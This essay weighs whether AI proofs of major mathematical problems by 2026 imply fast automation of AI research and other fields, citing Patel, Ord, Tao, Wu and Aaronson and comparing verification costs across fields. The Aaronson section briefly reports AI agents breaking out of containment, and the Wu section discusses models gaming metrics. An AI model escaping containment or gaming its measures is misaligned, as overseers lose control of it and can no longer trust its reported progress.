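Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thought AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel mentions METR's assessment of Anthropic and the habits of OpenAI's researchers as signs that AI already speeds up AI research. The heaviest 10% of users at OpenAI went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. These figures show how much the company is willing to spend on agents, but they don't measure how much faster its research goes. His main argument is an analogy with mathematics.

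AI models are extremely persistent and can connect ideas from many neighbouring fields. On well-defined mathematical problems with checkable answers, these strengths have been enough to settle questions that had occupied leading researchers for decades.

Patel then argues that much of AI research consists of such problems. A company wants to know whether a new recipe makes training more efficient or the model smarter. For initial training on text, researchers can measure this by the model's loss on text it has not seen. They don't need a theory of why the recipe works, and Patel points out that deep learning has advanced for a decade and a half without much new theory.

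Douglas also thinks that anyone could have made many of the advances in AI by trying enough combinations of known ideas. Before 2017, many researchers had already identified attention as a way to train in parallel and to pass information across long sequences, and he believes someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, a system that continuously searched published ideas today might find similar advances.

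The conclusion about other fields also depends on better learning algorithms being general. The transformer spread far beyond translation, and developers first got reasoning models to work on school mathematics and simple code. So Patel expects AI that is outstanding only at AI research to produce successors that are good at almost everything.

The proofs of 2026 are strong evidence for the first of these steps and much weaker evidence for the rest. If someone gives each of the four steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the whole argument has a probability of 0.8⁴, or 41%. Becoming certain of the first step, that AI can master well-defined problems, raises that to 51%. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a spectacular result, but anyone who doubted the argument because of its later steps should still doubt it.

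The analogy is also imperfect because an automated AI researcher could not test ideas as freely as an automated mathematician can. Checking a proof takes little effort compared with finding one, whereas AI experiments require scarce chips.

### What a proof leaves out

In August, about two weeks before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that people were too quick to write off human mathematicians. Machines took over numerical calculation in the twentieth century and much of algebra in the past 40 years. Ord expects proof to follow, but thinks asking good questions and opening new fields matter more.

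More statements could be written in a single line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe. Even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would never reach the interesting ones by going through them all. Ord also measures how much of a theorem's information is in the question. A theorem is a yes-or-no question plus its answer, and the answer is only one bit, so if a theorem takes 200 bits to write down, 199 of them are in the question.

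New fields go further, because they let people ask questions that nobody could have stated before. Probability theory did this in the seventeenth century, as did Descartes's union of geometry and arithmetic. Ord says there is very little evidence either way on whether AI can create new fields. Researchers have no good benchmark for this, so they also lack a good signal for training AI to do it. One possible reason, from a conversation between Patel and Grant Sanderson of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, is that it can take a century to find out whether a new concept was a breakthrough.

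Some mathematicians think AI already has more originality than this implies. Amit Sahai (2026) writes in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* that the systems he has worked with are producing beautiful new ideas that go well beyond impressive calculation. His impression is some evidence, since he is an expert user judging his own field. But a new idea can help with an existing problem without opening a new field.

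Patel accepts most of what Ord says but draws a different conclusion. He argues that since AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions, lacking that ability was less of a handicap than people might have expected. He adds that mathematicians mostly care about a conjecture because work on it may lead to new concepts, whereas an AI company would be delighted with a machine that worked through thousands of small, well-defined improvements.

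This reply is good but incomplete. An AI company already knows it wants to find out how to get a better model for the same money. But it still has to choose among many experiments, and each one uses chips that could have been used for another. That choice resembles the skill Ord describes. Kapoor and colleagues reported in November that AI agents' open-ended research papers had failed, which suggests that AI is still weak at this skill.

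Tao worries that proofs now arrive without understanding. Mathematicians announced three AI-assisted results on 20 November, and Tao listed them by how "digested" they were in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A readable proof about an idealised fluid came first, followed by a stronger Navier–Stokes result, without the outside force, whose written proof was still incomplete. The Riemann proof came last. According to Torres, Alpöge said that written versions of it ran to more than 250,000 pages. In *Math 2.0* (2026), a lecture on the future of mathematics, Tao proposes using AI to support the community of mathematicians and the understanding it provides, instead of concentrating on solving open problems automatically.

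This matters little for Patel's forecast, since a company can profit from a training recipe that nobody understands. It matters more for the claim that other fields will follow the same course as mathematics, because some fields require explanations. A judge, for example, has to give reasons that the losing side can follow, whereas a patient can benefit from a drug even if nobody knows how it works.

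### When the measure is the hard part

*If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) describes the view, now common among mathematicians, that solving problems was always a proxy for increasing human understanding. The proxy worked as long as people had to understand a problem to solve it. Now that AI can produce proofs nobody understands, the number of proofs is a much weaker measure of that understanding. Sanderson wants universities to give credit for explanations that make a result feel natural.

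Cindy Wu, writing on the social network X, raised a similar objection to Patel's argument. Before an AI system can improve on a metric, someone has to define the metric so that the system cannot game it. She considers this most of the work of building general AI, because it means turning vague concepts into exact ones. In her view, Patel skips this hard problem when he assumes that AI will automate the production of training data.

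Patel replies that good measures already exist. Reducing the loss on unseen text is what initial training is for, so he sees no gap there between the measure and the goal. He suggests others that do not depend on any particular method of building AI:

- how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen
- whether a system trained only on text from before 1700 can work out general relativity
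- how many open mathematical problems it can solve

Because learning algorithms are general, he adds, a real improvement should show up on many such measures at once.

That last point is his strongest, because a trick that inflates one score is unlikely to inflate all the others. The individual measures are less convincing. Loss on unseen text is hard to game, but it does not show which abilities a model has gained, and much recent progress has come from later stages of training. Developers could train models on thousands of video games until no new game was really unfamiliar. Models that solve open mathematical problems still cannot edit Patel's videos, so this measure has already diverged from general ability.

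AI systems cannot yet do much of this work, as METR found when it had models design tests of AI ability. Patel could answer that people can keep designing the measures while AI improves results on them. That would be enough if a few general measures could guide progress in every field. But if each field needs its own measures, and specialists have to keep repairing them as models learn to exploit them, Cindy Wu is right that most of the work lies in developing measures.

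### The result that sceptics had asked for

Some people think the time for such objections has passed. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago, he and many other computer scientists said there would be clear warnings before AI took over the world, and that the time to panic would be when those warnings came. Their examples were AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Prize problems. Both had happened by September 2026.

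Aaronson calls his present view the sceptical position of 2006, updated for the events of 2026. He has no patience with people who respond to each achievement by naming another that would convince them. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar point in November. Williams quotes him calling the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".

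Aaronson's complaint is strong if sceptics did name this test in advance. But his evidence is his recollection of what colleagues would have said, which he does not present as a record of predictions. The test also relied on an assumption that seemed obvious in 2006, that a machine able to solve such problems would be able to do most other things too. When such a machine arrived, it lacked many of those abilities, so either they will follow soon or the test measured less than people thought.

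A sceptic who reached the second conclusion only after the proof deserves Aaronson's scorn. But Chollet had already committed to it in 2019, and Ord published his essay before the result it seems to answer.

Changing what one values is also different from changing a prediction. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), the computer scientist Mark Braverman argues that moving the goalposts is part of a mathematician's job. He writes that if someone learned at noon how to make gold and its price collapsed by dinner, nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating. This is a fair defence of people who now value proofs less, but not of someone who predicted that AI would never find them.

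Aaronson agrees that AI's effects are very uneven and notes that he still unloads his own dishwasher. Tao says that AI cannot yet write a good textbook. Williams raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

In Litt's short history, language models in 2023 could write fluent essays but could not reliably do arithmetic, and three years later mathematics was their greatest strength. Litt finds it hard to imagine another year of progress like the last one, but he expects it anyway. A weakness in 2026 is therefore poor evidence of what AI will be unable to do in 2029. But AI improved so quickly at mathematics partly because answers could be checked perfectly and practice was unlimited, and neither is true of planning a wedding.

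### From software to management

In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, Po-Shen Loh (2026) applies the lesson of mathematics to every industry and job, and concludes that there will be too few people for all the work. But the cost of checking is a reason to expect large differences between fields. If one attempt in 100 succeeds in every field, finding a success takes an average of 100 checks, which costs far more in fields where each check is expensive.

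| Field | How people check a result | Cost of one check | Cost of finding one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Run the tests | $0.10 | $10 |
| Chemistry | Make the compound and measure it | $500 | $50,000 |
| Law | Have an experienced lawyer read the draft | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Management | Run the company that way for a year | $1 million | $100 million |

Software is the field closest to mathematics, so the argument correctly predicts that AI would transform it early. It also predicts slower progress where the hard part is working out what a program should do, as it was with Queensland's payroll system.

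In chemistry, AI should improve fastest where laboratories have already made the measurements, as they had for the Merck contest and for AlphaFold. New compounds still need new experiments. Chemists can therefore expect AI to suggest better compounds to make well before chemistry produces discoveries at the pace of mathematics, unless automated laboratories make experiments much cheaper.

Some legal work is easy to check. A program can confirm that a cited case exists and that a quotation is accurate, so AI should improve quickly at research and routine drafting. It should improve later at legal strategy, because it is hard to check whether an argument will persuade a judge. The lawyer who reads the draft can only guess, the ruling may take months, and nobody learns how a different argument would have done.

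Managers get the worst feedback, because a company cannot repeat a year with a different plan and a good result may be luck. Management therefore offers almost no checkable answers to train on. Patel's argument implies that AI will become good at management anyway, once automated researchers have found algorithms that learn from limited experience as people do. If Cindy Wu's objection is right, management will lag until someone can define good management in a form that a model cannot game. Both views predict further rapid progress in software, so new records there would not show which is right. An AI system that learned to run a department well after a few months on the job would be strong evidence for Patel's view.
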